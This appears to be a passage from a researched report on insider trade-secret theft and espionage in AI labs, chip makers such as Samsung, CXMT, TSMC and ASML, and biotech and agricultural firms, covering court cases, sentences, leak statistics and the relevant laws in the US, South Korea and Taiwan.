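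Even with access to those records, proving that a stolen secret was used could be hard. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* calls this one of the most difficult questions the xAI case would have raised. Unlike a stolen machine part, which may be recognisable in a competitor's product, a stolen training method may leave no identifiable trace in the finished model, and a competent rival could have discovered the same method independently.

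The allegations in Apple's dispute with OpenAI also combine two claims that a court has to separate. The first is that poached employees took files, and the second is that their new employer encouraged them or knowingly used the files. By Lin's reasoning, the first claim does not prove the second, however many employees moved.

An older case shows the kind of evidence that can connect the two. In December 2015 Anthony Levandowski, an engineer on Google's self-driving cars, downloaded about 14,000 files. He left the next month to found a company that Uber soon bought. Google's self-driving business, by then called Waymo, sued Uber after a supplier accidentally copied a Waymo employee into an email with a drawing of an Uber circuit board that looked like Waymo's. Uber settled in 2018 for shares worth about $245 million, without admitting to using any secrets. Levandowski later pleaded guilty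 to one count of trade-secret theft and was sentenced to 18 months in prison, half a year more than Ding, but President Trump pardoned him before he served any of it.

### Where changing jobs ends and theft begins

A developer in California can't stop its researchers from joining a rival. Since 1872, the state has refused to enforce most non-compete agreements, in which an employee promises not to work for a competitor for some time after leaving. Section 16600 of the Business and Professions Code now makes such promises void, with a few exceptions, such as for people who sell a business. The California Supreme Court confirmed in *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008) that even a narrow restriction on an employee is void. Since 2024, it has also been illegal for California employers to put such a clause in a contract or try to enforce one that an employee signed outside the state.

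An employer might instead argue that a researcher who knows its secrets will inevitably use them in a similar job, and ask a court to forbid the move. A California appeals court rejected this argument in 2002 because accepting it would turn an ordinary confidentiality agreement into a non-compete that the employee never signed. Courts in some other states have accepted the argument.

Federal law is similar. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, which lets companies bring civil suits in federal court, a judge cannot bar a person from taking a job altogether. Any conditions on the job must be based on evidence that the person threatens to misuse secrets, not just that the person knows them. xAI claimed that Li's alleged copying and written admission were such evidence. The order did not forbid OpenAI to employ him, but little of the engineering work there is unrelated to generative AI.

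Employees own their skill and experience, but not their employer's secrets. The table shows the usual legal position in California.

| What the employee does | Usual legal position |
|---|---|
| Joins a direct competitor the day after leaving | Lawful |
| Uses general skill, such as a talent for finding faults in large training runs | Lawful |
| Describes past work to an interviewer in general terms | Lawful |
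| Plans a competing company while still employed | Often lawful if done in his own time, but working for a competitor can breach the employment contract |
| Applies an unpublished training method from memory | Can be misappropriation, though it is hard to prove |
| Keeps confidential files after leaving | Usually a breach of contract, and a crime if the employee has the required intent |
| Copies secrets in order to use them at a new company | Trade-secret theft |

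The hardest cases involve memory. A researcher might spend six months at one developer discovering that a certain training method fails, and then join another. If she steers her new colleagues away from it, she may save them the six months without disclosing any documents. The knowledge could be a trade secret, and in principle she has no more right to use a secret she remembers than one she copied. But she can't forget it, and a court could hardly order her to recommend a method she knows will fail. Companies therefore sue mostly over files, which leave a record.

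Ding did several of the things listed in the table, but he went to prison for the copying. Looking for another job was lawful. Secretly working for Rongshu and running Zhisuan conflicted with his agreement not to do outside work related to Google's business. That alone would have been a matter for Google and perhaps a civil court.

California's rule has benefits as well as drawbacks. The law professor Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that it helped Silicon Valley overtake the technology companies around Boston, because engineers spread useful knowledge as they changed jobs. Evidence from Michigan supports the idea that workers change jobs more often when non-competes aren't enforced. The state began enforcing them in 1985, apparently by accident, and a later study by Matt Marx and colleagues found that its inventors then changed employers about 8% less often than they otherwise would have. Movement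 between employers helps AI developers when they hire but hurts them when their own staff leave.

Other places let employers restrict departing staff more. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had kept some of its staff in Britain from joining competitors for up to a year, while continuing to pay them. After a year, much of what a researcher remembers about training models is out of date, so the delay protects secrets held in memory, which access logs cannot do. It would do little against someone like Ding, who started his company before he resigned and intended to run it in China, where an American or British employer would struggle to enforce a noncompete agreement.

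The cases add little support to the idea that newcomers are more dangerous than established staff. Ding was well established at Google when he began copying. Li and Alfozan each allegedly acted less than 18 months after joining, but short service was normal at their companies. xAI was only about two years old when it sued Li, so nobody could have worked there for long.

### Why a state's hand is hard to prove

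Prosecutors usually prove an intent to benefit a foreign government through communications, payments or a documented relationship, according to The Next Web's account of the Ding ruling, *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. Much of that evidence is abroad. An American court cannot make a Chinese ministry hand over its files or a Saudi official testify, and intelligence agencies may prefer losing a case to revealing how they intercepted a message.

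Prosecutors have had more success when a state-owned company paid for the secrets. Walter Liew, a Californian consultant, sold DuPont's methods for making titanium dioxide, a white pigment, to companies in China's state-owned Pangang group. He employed a retired DuPont engineer who knew the process, and Pangang companies paid Liew more than $20 million under written contracts. A jury convicted him of economic espionage in 2014, and he received 15 years in prison. The contracts showed who would benefit and that Liew knew it. But the government never convicted Pangang itself, and it dropped the case that Sidley described.

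Ding had no such customer when he copied Google's files. He had an offer from a private company and then started one of his own. The Chinese government shapes the market for AI through funding, purchases and public targets, so a founder who cites national policy to investors may be doing what any sensible founder there would do. Ding's slides are weak evidence of loyalty to the state because he would probably have made much the same ones if he had only wanted money.

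A government can also benefit from thefts that it never ordered. If it advertises grants for experts who bring useful technology home, some employees may steal in the hope of winning one, without any official contacting them first. Section 1831 can cover such a thief, but prosecutors still have to prove that he had the government in mind when he took the files. They have little evidence of that when an engineer copies files first and looks for money later, as Ding seems to have done.

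Because an intelligence service's involvement can be hard to prove, some thieves counted as acting for themselves may have had help that nobody discovered. An employee who stole for a careful service, with no traceable payments or messages, would look in court much like one who stole for himself, and would probably be convicted only of theft. Ding is an unlikely example, because Chhabria found that evidence of such involvement was lacking and that the existing evidence suggested Ding wanted to get rich.

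## Espionage in the semiconductor industry

Chip makers have lost secrets to their own engineers for decades, and several companies that received those secrets have since had time to build factories and sell products. Their cases give some idea of how much a stolen document helps a company that still has to turn it into a product.

### Designs, recipes and the people who know them

A chip design is a detailed plan of a chip's circuits. To make the chip, a manufacturer also needs a process recipe, which lists the production steps in order and the machine, materials and conditions for each. Equipment settings are finer adjustments, such as to gas pressure or exposure time, that make a step work on a particular machine.

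Samsung's recipe for 18-nanometre DRAM, a generation of the working memory used in computers and phones, has about 620 steps, and a factory has to get nearly all of them right because small errors add up. For example, if each step independently ruined one chip in 1,000, about 54% of chips would survive (0.999^620). If each step ruined one chip in 100, only 0.2% would survive. These error rates are invented, and real steps vary in difficulty.

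Engineers learn how to run a chip-making process over years of failed batches, and they write little of it down. An experienced engineer knows which settings can drift a little and which machine is likely to have caused a given fault in a finished wafer. Most engineers specialise in one part of the process, such as etching, so a company that wants to copy the whole process has to hire people from several specialisms.

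### Samsung, SK hynix and CXMT

China's largest DRAM maker, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), started in 2016 by hiring engineers from Samsung, then the only company mass-producing the latest generation of DRAM. Samsung had spent 1.6 trillion won (over $1 billion) developing it. South Korean prosecutors say CXMT received 2.6 trillion won from a local Chinese government and planned from the start to obtain Samsung's process, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Prosecutors Indict Former Samsung Executive and Others for Leaking ‘K-Semiconductor’ Technology*.

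Prosecutors call CXMT's alleged plan to steal Samsung's DRAM technology Project Hefei, after CXMT's home city. In August 2016, CXMT reportedly tried to make 18-nanometre chips from what its engineers could collectively remember, but their memories were not good enough. *Chinese chipmaker CXMT allegedly used a written roadmap to steal Samsung DRAM*, from Tom's Hardware, describes court documents that give the plan's alleged timetable. CXMT would get the recipe by September 2016, hire key engineers by October, finish development in July 2017 and make 10,000 wafers a month by August 2018.

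The next month a Samsung engineer named Park, who was about to join CXMT, allegedly copied the recipe by hand onto 12 pages and carried them out of the building. He avoided phones and computers for fear of Samsung's security systems, according to Financial News' *'Economic Spies' Undermining the Future* (2025), an editorial based on the prosecutors' account. It also reported that CXMT offered engineers two to four times their salary and set up a fake fertiliser company to get around Samsung's restrictions on joining competitors. Members of the group allegedly agreed to send four heart symbols if they were arrested.

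Prosecutors told Reuters that CXMT also obtained technology from SK hynix, South Korea's other big memory maker, through one of that company's suppliers.

One of the recruits, Jeon, later testified that David Wang, then CXMT's chief executive, summoned the company's Korean staff in late 2016, demanded all the Samsung recipes and equipment information they had, and threatened to report them to the Korean government if they refused. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Ex-Samsung employee's chip leak sentence cut on appeal* reported that the court took Jeon's testimony in a related case into account when it shortened his sentence, so he had a reason to be helpful. The alleged threat also cannot explain Park's copying, which happened earlier. But it is plausible that an engineer who has already taken his old employer's secrets to a rival is easy to blackmail for more.

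The case came to court in stages. Prosecutors charged Kim, a former Samsung department head, in January 2024 and Jeon in May 2025, according to Digitimes, and announced ten indictments that December. The main outcomes so far are:

| Person | Role at CXMT | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kim | Headed the first phase of development | Convicted; six years and four months in prison and a fine of 200 million won after a retrial in April 2026 |
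| Jeon | Oversaw investment in equipment | Convicted; an appeal court cut his sentence from seven years to five in October 2026 |
| Yang | Headed the second phase of development | On trial, along with former leaders of teams covering eight key processes |
| Park | Allegedly supplied the handwritten recipe | Wanted through Interpol; not tried |

A court had first sentenced Kim to seven years in prison in February 2025, and an appeal court had reduced this to six. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ordered a retrial in a decision that widened criminal liability for industrial espionage, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Samsung engineer handed 6-year jail sentence in South Korea over China leak*. Prosecutors had sought 20 years. CXMT did not immediately respond to questions about the verdict, and no court has convicted the company.

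Prosecutors say CXMT used the stolen technology throughout development, adapted it to Chinese equipment and began mass production of this class of DRAM in 2023. If so, production began about seven years after CXMT got the recipe and about five years after the alleged target. The notes may have saved CXMT a great deal of trial and error, but the company clearly still had to get the process working in its own factory.

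CXMT's share of the DRAM market rose from 1% in 2022 to 7.6% in the first quarter of 2026, making it the world's fourth-largest producer, according to *China's CXMT Stole Samsung's Semiconductor Technology* (Son, Lee and Kim, 2026). In October 2026 CXMT said it would launch server memory with a more compact cell by the end of the year. The design could fit 50% more cells into the same area, and neither Korean company has announced a production date for its own version. Nobody had confirmed CXMT's yields, customers or shipments, according to *CXMT's new DRAM tech to test Korean memory makers' dominance* (The Korea Times, 2026). If the product works, CXMT will have advanced well beyond the 2016 recipe.

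Prosecutors estimate that the theft cost Samsung about 5 trillion won in sales in 2024 alone, and put the eventual damage at tens of trillions. They based the annual figure on changes in market share, which is questionable because Samsung also had trouble competing with SK hynix. CXMT also had lawful help. Son and colleagues point out that it acquired patents originating at Qimonda, a German memory maker, and recruited people from Qimonda, Infineon, Micron and Taiwanese firms. If CXMT would have reached the same position two years later without the theft, the damage would be two years of lost sales, or 10 trillion won at the prosecutors' annual rate, and would not keep growing for as long as CXMT stayed in business.

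### Micron, UMC and Fujian Jinhua

In 2016 Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese state-owned company trying to enter the DRAM market, agreed to pay United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC), a Taiwanese manufacturer, to develop the technology. UMC made chips designed by other companies and had no DRAM process of its own, so it hired people from the Taiwanese subsidiary of Micron, an American memory maker.

According to UMC's later admissions, summarised in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Taiwan Company Pleads Guilty to Trade Secret Theft in Criminal Case*, Stephen Chen, one of the recruits, led the negotiations with Jinhua. He also hired two more Micron employees, J.T. Ho and Kenny Wang, who brought confidential files. UMC's IT department found Micron's material on Ho's computer. Chen then approved two laptops that were not connected to the company network so that staff could use the files undetected.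 Wang used one of the files to adjust UMC's design rules, which limit how small and how close together the parts of a chip can be.

Taiwanese investigators searched UMC's offices in February 2017. During the search, Ho and Wang asked a colleague to hide papers, USB drives, a phone and a laptop. Chen became president of Jinhua the same month. Micron sued UMC and Jinhua that December, and American prosecutors charged both companies and the three men in 2018.

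UMC pleaded guilty in October 2020 to one count of trade-secret theft, paid a $60 million fine and agreed to cooperate against Jinhua. But in February 2024, Judge Maxine Chesney found Jinhua not guilty after a trial without a jury. She concluded that prosecutors had not proved that the company misappropriated Micron's data, according to Bloomberg. Jinhua said it had always operated within the law, Yicai Global reported.

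The two outcomes are compatible because UMC's plea established what UMC had done, while prosecutors still had to prove Jinhua's own conduct and knowledge. Chen moved to Jinhua after the files had reached UMC, so his move, though it looks suspicious, does not show what Jinhua knew when it signed the contract. xAI had a similar problem when it sued OpenAI. A partner company makes the beneficiary's role harder to prove because it adds another step between the thief and the beneficiary.

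Jinhua's plans to mass-produce DRAM stalled anyway. According to GDN Online's *Chinese firm Fujian Jinhua cleared of US allegations*, in 2018 the US government had put Jinhua on a list of firms that cannot buy American components, software or technology. Jinhua needed American machines, so despite its acquittal it suffered much more than CXMT has from the convictions of its former employees. The trade restriction was effective because it did not depend on proof of theft, but that also meant it could ruin a company that had stolen nothing.

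### TSMC and Tokyo Electron

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's advanced processors. The best-known theft of its secrets benefited one of its own suppliers. Chen Li-ming left TSMC for the Taiwanese subsidiary of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, and worked there in marketing. Between late 2023 and early 2025 he repeatedly asked former colleagues for confidential information about how TSMC etches unwanted material off wafers in its new 2-nanometre process. He wanted to help Tokyo Electron improve its machines and win more orders from TSMC.

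TSMC noticed irregularities through an internal investigation and reported them on 8 July 2025, according to the Taipei Times (2026). Prosecutors detained Chen and two TSMC engineers, Wu Ping-chun and Ko Yi-ping, that month. The prosecutors later found more TSMC secrets in the supplier's cloud storage and charged a third TSMC engineer, Chen Wei-chieh, and a Tokyo Electron employee accused of destroying evidence.

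In April 2026 a court sentenced Chen Li-ming to ten years in prison, Chen Wei-chieh to six, Wu to three and Ko to two. The ten- and six-year terms became final in July, as Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* reported. The employee who destroyed evidence received a suspended sentence and was still appealing.

The court also fined Tokyo Electron's subsidiary NT$150 million, about $4.8 million, for failing to supervise Chen Li-ming adequately. It suspended the fine on condition that the company pay TSMC NT$100 million and the treasury NT$50 million. UDN's *台積電洩密案 東京威力公司不上訴確定* reported that the company had admitted the offence, cooperated with investigators and settled with TSMC. The parent company said that neither the court nor its own inquiry had found any organisational involvement.

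Nobody has shown that Tokyo Electron sold a machine improved with the stolen information. The judge found that Chen mainly wanted to "improve his personal work performance" (Chan, 2026, *Taiwan court sentences ex-Tokyo Electron staff to 10 years*). But a supplier that learns how TSMC etches its chips can sell that knowledge to TSMC's competitors, and an honest supplier could lose an order to it. These risks make a ten-year sentence easier to justify, even for a salesman who wanted to sell TSMC better equipment.

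In July 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors indicted a former TSMC deputy manager for allegedly copying 21 confidential documents. They linked the case to a Chinese company that analyses semiconductor materials, and said the case came out of an inquiry into a suspected espionage network with ties to the Chinese military (James, 2026, *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China*).

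### ASML and XTAL

The Dutch company ASML makes lithography machines, which use light to print circuits onto wafers. It is the only supplier of the most advanced type, which uses extreme ultraviolet light. Export controls keep these machines from Chinese companies such as CXMT. ASML also sells software that corrects for the way light blurs very small patterns.

In 2015 ASML discovered that employees of its Californian software subsidiary had shared confidential material with XTAL, a start-up founded by former colleagues. According to evidence at a civil trial, one engineer had taken about two million lines of source code. A jury awarded ASML $223 million in November 2018, and a court later entered a judgment of $845 million. XTAL had gone bankrupt by then, so ASML could not expect to collect most of the money, but it obtained much of XTAL's intellectual property.

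XTAL had made a competing product and won business from Samsung, an ASML customer. Its founder had also set up a Chinese company, Dongfang Jingyuan. In early 2022 ASML warned that Dongfang might be selling products that infringed ASML's intellectual property rights, which Dongfang disputed. Dutch newspapers had presented the original theft as Chinese espionage, but ASML's chief executive at the time, Peter Wennink, rejected that description. He may have been right that a few employees wanted to start a rival business, but ASML had many Chinese customers and therefore a commercial reason to deny that it was espionage.

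ASML has had at least two further incidents. In February 2023 it disclosed that a former employee in China had taken data about its technology, though it did not expect the theft to seriously damage its business. In July 2025 a court in Rotterdam sentenced a Russian engineer who had worked at ASML to three years in prison for breaching sanctions by passing chip-making files to a contact in Russia and helping with a production line. The court did not find it proved that anyone had paid him. Two months earlier the Netherlands had widened its espionage law to cover people who pass sensitive information to a foreign government knowing that this could do serious harm, even if the information is not a state secret. The maximum sentence is normally eight years.

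### Hao Zhang and Tianjin University

Hao Zhang and Wei Pang met as doctoral students at the University of Southern California, where they worked on acoustic filters, tiny components that let a phone pick out one radio signal from many. After graduating, Zhang joined Skyworks in Massachusetts and Pang joined Avago in Colorado, both American makers of such filters. By 2007 they were planning a business of their own in China. Tianjin University, a state institution, agreed to back it, and the two men kept their American jobs while they prepared. They resigned in 2009, became professors at Tianjin and formed a company, ROFS Microsystem, with the university.

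Avago became suspicious after it saw patent applications that described its technology. In 2011 Pang's former manager visited the Tianjin laboratory and recognised some of Avago's work there. American agents arrested Zhang in 2015 when he flew to Los Angeles for a conference. In 2020 a judge convicted him of economic espionage and trade-secret theft and sentenced him to 18 months in prison. Pang stayed in China and has not faced trial.

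ROFS went on to manufacture filters. The conviction does not show how much of the company's later output depended on the stolen designs, since both founders were experts who could have developed much of it themselves.

Zhang's case resembles that of Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer, who also planned a Chinese company while working for an American one. But Zhang and Pang dealt with Tianjin University, a state university, before they resigned, whereas prosecutors' evidence of Ding's interest in government customers dated only from after his main uploads. Those early dealings gave the judge in Zhang's case much better evidence that Zhang intended to benefit the Chinese state.

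### How many cases South Korea and Taiwan count

South Korea publishes two counts of technology leaks that show different trends. The National Intelligence Service (NIS) counts the leaks abroad that it has detected. The police count cases in which they have caught suspects. Their overall total includes leaks between Korean companies, but the table shows only leaks abroad. The NIS figures come from Seoul Shinmun's *中으로” 5년간 반도체 기술 40건 해외로 샜다…핵심 기술도 뚫려* (2026). The police figures for 2025 and the shares involving China come from Korea JoongAng Daily's *China linked to over half of Korea's outbound technology leaks last year* (2026).

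| Year | NIS: leaks abroad | Police: leaks abroad | Police: to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 20 | 12 | 6 |
| 2023 | 23 | 22 | 15 |
| 2024 | 23 | 27 | 20 |
| 2025 | 19 | 33 | 18 |

The police count nearly tripled in three years while the NIS count hardly changed, so the increase may be due more to policing than to theft. The Asia Business Daily's *Police Record 'Highest Ever Arrests' for Overseas Technology Leaks* presented the 2024 figure as a record for arrests, a more cautious claim than a record for leaks.

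The NIS and police counts also differ in the share of cases that involve semiconductors. Semiconductors made up 40 of the 107 leaks that the NIS detected from 2021 to 2025, or 37%, according to The Korea Times' *Nearly 4 in 10 Korean industrial technology leaks involve semiconductors* (2026). Displays came second with 21. Only five of the 33 overseas cases that the police counted in 2025, or 15%, involved semiconductors. One likely reason for the difference is that an intelligence agency looks hardest at the technologies the government most wants to protect.

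In the police figures for 2025, current or former employees were responsible for 148 of the 179 domestic and foreign cases. Small and medium-sized companies were the victims in 155 cases, which the police linked to weaker security and less attractive working conditions. But these companies employ roughly four-fifths of South Korea's workers, so they would probably suffer most of the leaks even if their security were no worse than Samsung's.

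Taiwan's best-known official figure counts cases of suspected illegal recruitment. In March 2025 the Ministry of Justice Investigation Bureau said it had investigated more than 100 cases of suspected illegal poaching of workers by Chinese companies since setting up a task force in late 2020. It had just searched premises connected with 11 companies, including SMIC, China's largest contract chip maker. Chinese companies need permission to operate in Taiwan, and the bureau alleged that some had disguised themselves as Taiwanese or foreign firms. A company can break these rules without stealing any documents, so the figure cannot be added to a count of thefts or compared with the Korean figures.

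### Laws for key technologies

Both countries give special protection to technologies listed by their governments. South Korea's Industrial Technology Protection Act, passed in 2006, calls them national core technologies, and they include Samsung's 18-nanometre DRAM process. Companies need government approval to export some of them and must report the export of others. The act also provides for confidentiality agreements and for managing specialists' job changes. Leaking a core technology abroad carries at least three years in prison, though judges can reduce or suspend the sentence.

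In July 2025 South Korea raised the maximum fine for this offence from 1.5 billion won to 6.5 billion. Under the amended law, prosecutors no longer have to prove that the defendant intended the technology to be used abroad, only that the defendant knew it would be. The amendment also covers brokers who arrange leaks. In October 2025 police froze 380 million won in assets belonging to a man who allegedly ran an unregistered agency supplying skilled chip workers to a Chinese company.

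South Korea's espionage law previously applied only to spying for an enemy state, in practice North Korea. According to Moon (2026), in *Beyond North Korea, Seoul's spy law targets tech theft*, a version that took effect on 13 September 2026 covers other foreign countries and gives prosecutors a new way to pursue serious foreign-linked theft of state secrets. Its usefulness against trade-secret theft will depend largely on whether judges accept that a private company's recipe can be a state secret. The new version cannot apply to what CXMT's recruits did in 2016.

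Taiwan amended its National Security Act in 2022 to protect national core key technologies, including methods of making chips at 14 nanometres or below. Stealing such a technology for China or another foreign power carries five to 12 years in prison. Taking one for use outside Taiwan without permission carries three to ten years. For this second offence, prosecutors need not prove an intent to benefit a foreign government, so the act could reach employees who helped a Japanese supplier. The American espionage case against Ding failed on the question of that intent. The Tokyo Electron case produced the first verdict under the amendment, according to Jiji Press' *TSMC機密竊取案*.

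Heavier sentences do not recover the technology. Jeon received his first sentence almost ten years after he joined CXMT. Son and colleagues propose letting prosecutors ask a court to ban the use of a stolen technology before they charge anyone, and even to halt production. A Korean court could enforce such an order against a company in South Korea but could do little about a factory in Hefei, except perhaps stop Korean suppliers from serving it.

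### Hiring in a hurry

The evidence that haste leads to theft is strongest for the companies that receive the secrets. If the prosecutors are right about Project Hefei, CXMT gave itself less than a year to develop a process that only Samsung had mastered. UMC had promised Jinhua a kind of chip that UMC had never made. A company in that position has to recruit people who already know how to do the work. Each of them knows only part of the process, so the company tries to hire a whole team. Early recruits help find the others, as Chen did at UMC when he hired Ho and Wang.

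An alleged attempt to copy an entire Samsung factory followed the same pattern on a larger scale. In 2023 South Korean prosecutors charged a 65-year-old former Samsung executive with obtaining blueprints and clean-room designs to build a chip plant in Xi'an, close to Samsung's own. The Korea Times' *Ex-Samsung exec charged with stealing trade secrets to create copycat chip factory* (2023) reported prosecutors' claims that the technology was worth at least 300 billion won ($233 million) and that he had hired about 200 people from Samsung and SK hynix. The plant was never built because a promised investment fell through. He denied the allegations.

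A new manufacturer in a hurry can still avoid theft by hiring experienced people, buying patents and accepting that development will take longer. CXMT also hired from Qimonda and Infineon, and nobody has shown that those recruits brought stolen files. The danger comes when a manufacturer sets a deadline that it can meet only if recruits bring their old employer's process recipe.

Samsung lost engineers to CXMT, which was willing to pay them far more. CXMT paid Jeon about 2.9 billion won over six years, or roughly 480 million won a year, including incentives and stock options. Son and colleagues want companies to offer key researchers larger long-term bonuses, more shares and a career path that does not require them to become managers. Doubling the pay of 1,000 engineers who each earned 200 million won would cost Samsung 200 billion won a year, 4% of the annual loss that prosecutors attribute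 to the theft. But a state-backed rival could raise its offer again, and it would need to persuade only a few of those engineers.

There is much less evidence that the victims' own rapid hiring was to blame. Kim had headed a department at Samsung, and Yang had been an executive there. Chen Li-ming had already left TSMC and relied on old friends there. All three could do so much damage because they had worked at these companies long enough to know what was valuable and whom to ask. Stricter checks on new recruits would probably not have stopped any of them.

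## Espionage in biotechnology and agricultural science

As in the chip industry, most of the known thieves in biotechnology were established scientists, and several were building their own businesses while still employed. Some took files, and others took living material, which they could grow.

### Documents, cells and seeds

A drug candidate is a molecule that a company is testing as a possible medicine. Patents often disclose its structure, so the secrets tend to be the research behind it, the test results and the alternatives that failed. Before testing a drug on people, a company sends American regulators an Investigational New Drug application, a confidential file on the product's design and testing. Many newer drugs are proteins made by living cells. To manufacture one, a company needs a cell line, which is a population of altered cells that keeps dividing and producing the protein.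 It also needs written procedures for growing the cells and purifying the product.

A thief can multiply a stolen seed line without knowing how the developer made it. If each rice plant yields 500 usable seeds (an illustrative figure), 300 stolen seeds become 150,000 after one season and 75 million after two. Hybrid crops such as most American maize are harder to copy because their seeds do not breed true, so a thief needs the inbred parent lines. Mo Hailong, who worked for a Chinese seed company and was an outsider to the companies he stole from, took parent lines from fields in the American Midwest. Prosecutors estimated that developing one parent line takes five to eight years and at least $30 million. Mo pleaded guilty in 2016, and a judge sentenced him to three years in prison.

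Weiqiang Zhang bred rice for Ventria Bioscience, a Kansas company that had engineered the plant to make human proteins for medical use. Ventria kept its seeds behind locked doors with card readers, but these controls did not stop Zhang, an insider, from storing hundreds of them at home without permission. In the summer of 2013 staff from a Chinese crop institute visited him there, and customs officers later found Ventria's seeds in the visitors' luggage as they left the country, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese Scientist Sentenced to Prison In Theft of Engineered Rice*.

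The delegation also visited Wengui Yan, a US government rice researcher in Arkansas. Yan had refused Zhang's request for seeds because they were protected. But when Yan pleaded guilty to making false statements, the Justice Department said he had gone with the visitors to a rice farm where he knew they would have a chance to steal seeds. According to Security Boulevard's *Agro-Espionage* (2018), prosecutors dropped the more serious charges and Yan received a 20-month sentence.

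### Six cases that ended in prison

The table lists the main convictions. The GlaxoSmithKline sentences come from Chagares (2022), an appeal opinion in *United States of America v. Yu Xue*, and the Genentech sentences come from Fierce Pharma's *In trade secrets case, ex-Genentech staffer and husband get 6-month prison sentences*.

| Employer and insider | What the insider took | Beneficiary | Prison sentence |
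|---|---|---|---|
| GlaxoSmithKline (GSK): Yu Xue | About 200 documents, including research on antibody drugs and how to make them | Renopharma, a Chinese company she co-founded | 8 months; 59 days for her co-founder Tao Li |
| Genentech: Xanthe Lam | Confidential information on four drugs | JHL Biotech, a Taiwanese start-up | 6 months each for Lam and her husband; a year and a day each for JHL's two founders |
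| Dow AgroSciences and Cargill: Kexue Huang | Secrets about organic insecticides and a component of a new food product | Universities tied to the Chinese state, and his own planned business | 87 months |
| Ventria: Weiqiang Zhang | Hundreds of engineered rice seeds | A Chinese state crop institute | 121 months |
| Monsanto: Haitao Xiang | An algorithm used in farming software | The Chinese government | 29 months |
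| Nationwide Children's Hospital: Yu Zhou and Li Chen | At least five secrets about exosomes, tiny particles that cells release | Their own company in China | 33 months for Zhou; 30 for Chen |

Some prosecutions in this field have also failed. In 2013 prosecutors in Indianapolis charged two former Eli Lilly scientists, Guoqing Cao and Shuyu Li, over drug research that allegedly went to a Chinese company, but they dropped all the charges the following year. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2018) called Yu Xue's guilty plea a significant win for the Justice Department after embarrassing setbacks in cases against Chinese American scientists.

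### Side businesses and family firms

In three of the six cases, insiders founded or secretly worked for another company while still employed. Yu Xue had been at GSK for six years when she and her partners set up Renopharma in 2012. Lucy Xi, another GSK scientist whose husband was a Renopharma director, also supplied the company with documents. Xue's brother Gongda, a cancer researcher at an institute in Switzerland, founded his own company, and the siblings exchanged their employers' research by email. In one message, quoted in *United States of America v. Gongda Xue* (Bibas, 2023), he warned his sister that two files were "highly confidential" and told her to find an excuse for working on the subject without mentioning his laboratory. A jury convicted him on ten counts and acquitted him on two. He was free after about nine months in jail and two years of home detention.

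According to the Justice Department, Xanthe Lam had worked at Genentech since 1986 and began passing on its secrets in 2009. Rose Lin, a co-founder of JHL, later arranged for Lam to work secretly as JHL's head of formulation while still employed full-time at Genentech. Lin paid Lam through Lam's husband, Allen, and JHL staff wrote to her at his email address. Genentech's lawyers told BioSpace, for its article *JHL's Judas Kiss*, that an anonymous whistleblower had alerted the company, which found folders marked "JHL" in backups of Lam's files. Lam kept working there for six months, unaware that her employer knew, while the government obtained a search warrant.

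Zhou and Chen, a married couple, worked in separate laboratories at the same hospital and started a company in China to sell what they had taken. Law & Crime's *California Husband and Wife Plead Guilty to Smuggling and Fraud Charges* reported that another married couple, Chenyan Wu and Lianchun Chen, had gathered an American drug company's confidential mRNA research to help Wu's laboratory in China. Wu admitted smuggling, and Lianchun Chen admitted computer fraud.

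Family members are convenient partners for this kind of theft. Emails between spouses look ordinary, and a company can pay one spouse for work that the other does. Employers can require staff to declare outside businesses, including a spouse's. Someone with a secret second job will probably lie when declaring, but a lie is easier to prove than the theft of a document.

New lawsuits describe similar arrangements. In September 2026 Beam Therapeutics, which develops treatments that change single letters of DNA, alleged that one of its scientists had stolen secrets and used them to launch a Chinese rival, YolTech, while still working at Beam (Incorvaia, 2026, *Beam Therapeutics sues base editing rival, claims former scientist stole secrets*). Beam sued YolTech and Serapha Bio, which had licensed YolTech's treatment for a rare disease. Serapha denies the claims (Wu, 2026, *Beam sues 2 biotechs,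 alleging theft of base editing trade secrets*). Even if the scientist did what Beam alleges, a court would still have to decide what Serapha knew when it bought the licence.

Agensys made a similar complaint in June, accusing an American cancer research company and two alleged Chinese affiliates of stealing information about antibodies, according to Law360's *Agensys Sues Biopharmas For Alleged Trade Secret Theft*. In 2025, prosecutors in Texas charged Yunhai Li, a former researcher at the MD Anderson cancer centre, with trade-secret theft after border officers confronted him at an airport as he was leaving for China, according to an announcement carried in the Northeast Herald's *Chinese doctor accused of trying to smuggle cancer research*. The state charge carries two to ten years in prison.

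### How far the Chinese state was involved

Most of the thefts were self-directed. The GSK, Genentech and Nationwide insiders all stole for businesses in which they or a relative had a stake or a job. There is no public evidence that any insider in the six cases took the job to spy, or that a state threatened any of them. Most had been in their posts for at least four years before they began stealing.

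Huang's conduct at Cargill is an exception. He left Dow in February 2008, joined Cargill the next month, and stole one of Cargill's secrets within 16 months, while he was still passing on Dow's. Cargill could hardly have discovered the risk through a background check, because nobody had yet charged him with anything.

Huang had mixed motives. While at Dow he took a post at a Chinese university without the company's knowledge, and he admitted intending to benefit universities tied to the Chinese government. He also looked for factories in China that would let him compete with Dow, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Sentenced to 87 Months in Prison for Economic Espionage*. Zhang's motives are less clear. The seeds went to employees of a state institute, but prosecutors did not explain in their public account who first suggested the transfer or whether anyone paid him.

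Xiang comes closest to an employee whom a state recruited after he was hired. He joined Monsanto in 2008 as an imaging scientist. According to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Who Worked at Monsanto Indicted on Economic Espionage Charges*, he used his experience there to promote himself to the Chinese government and won a place in a talent programme. Within a year he had resigned and bought a one-way ticket to China. Officials searched him at the airport in June 2017 but let him fly. Investigators later found the algorithm on one of his devices. He worked at a Chinese state soil-science institute until agents arrested him on his return to the United States in 2019.

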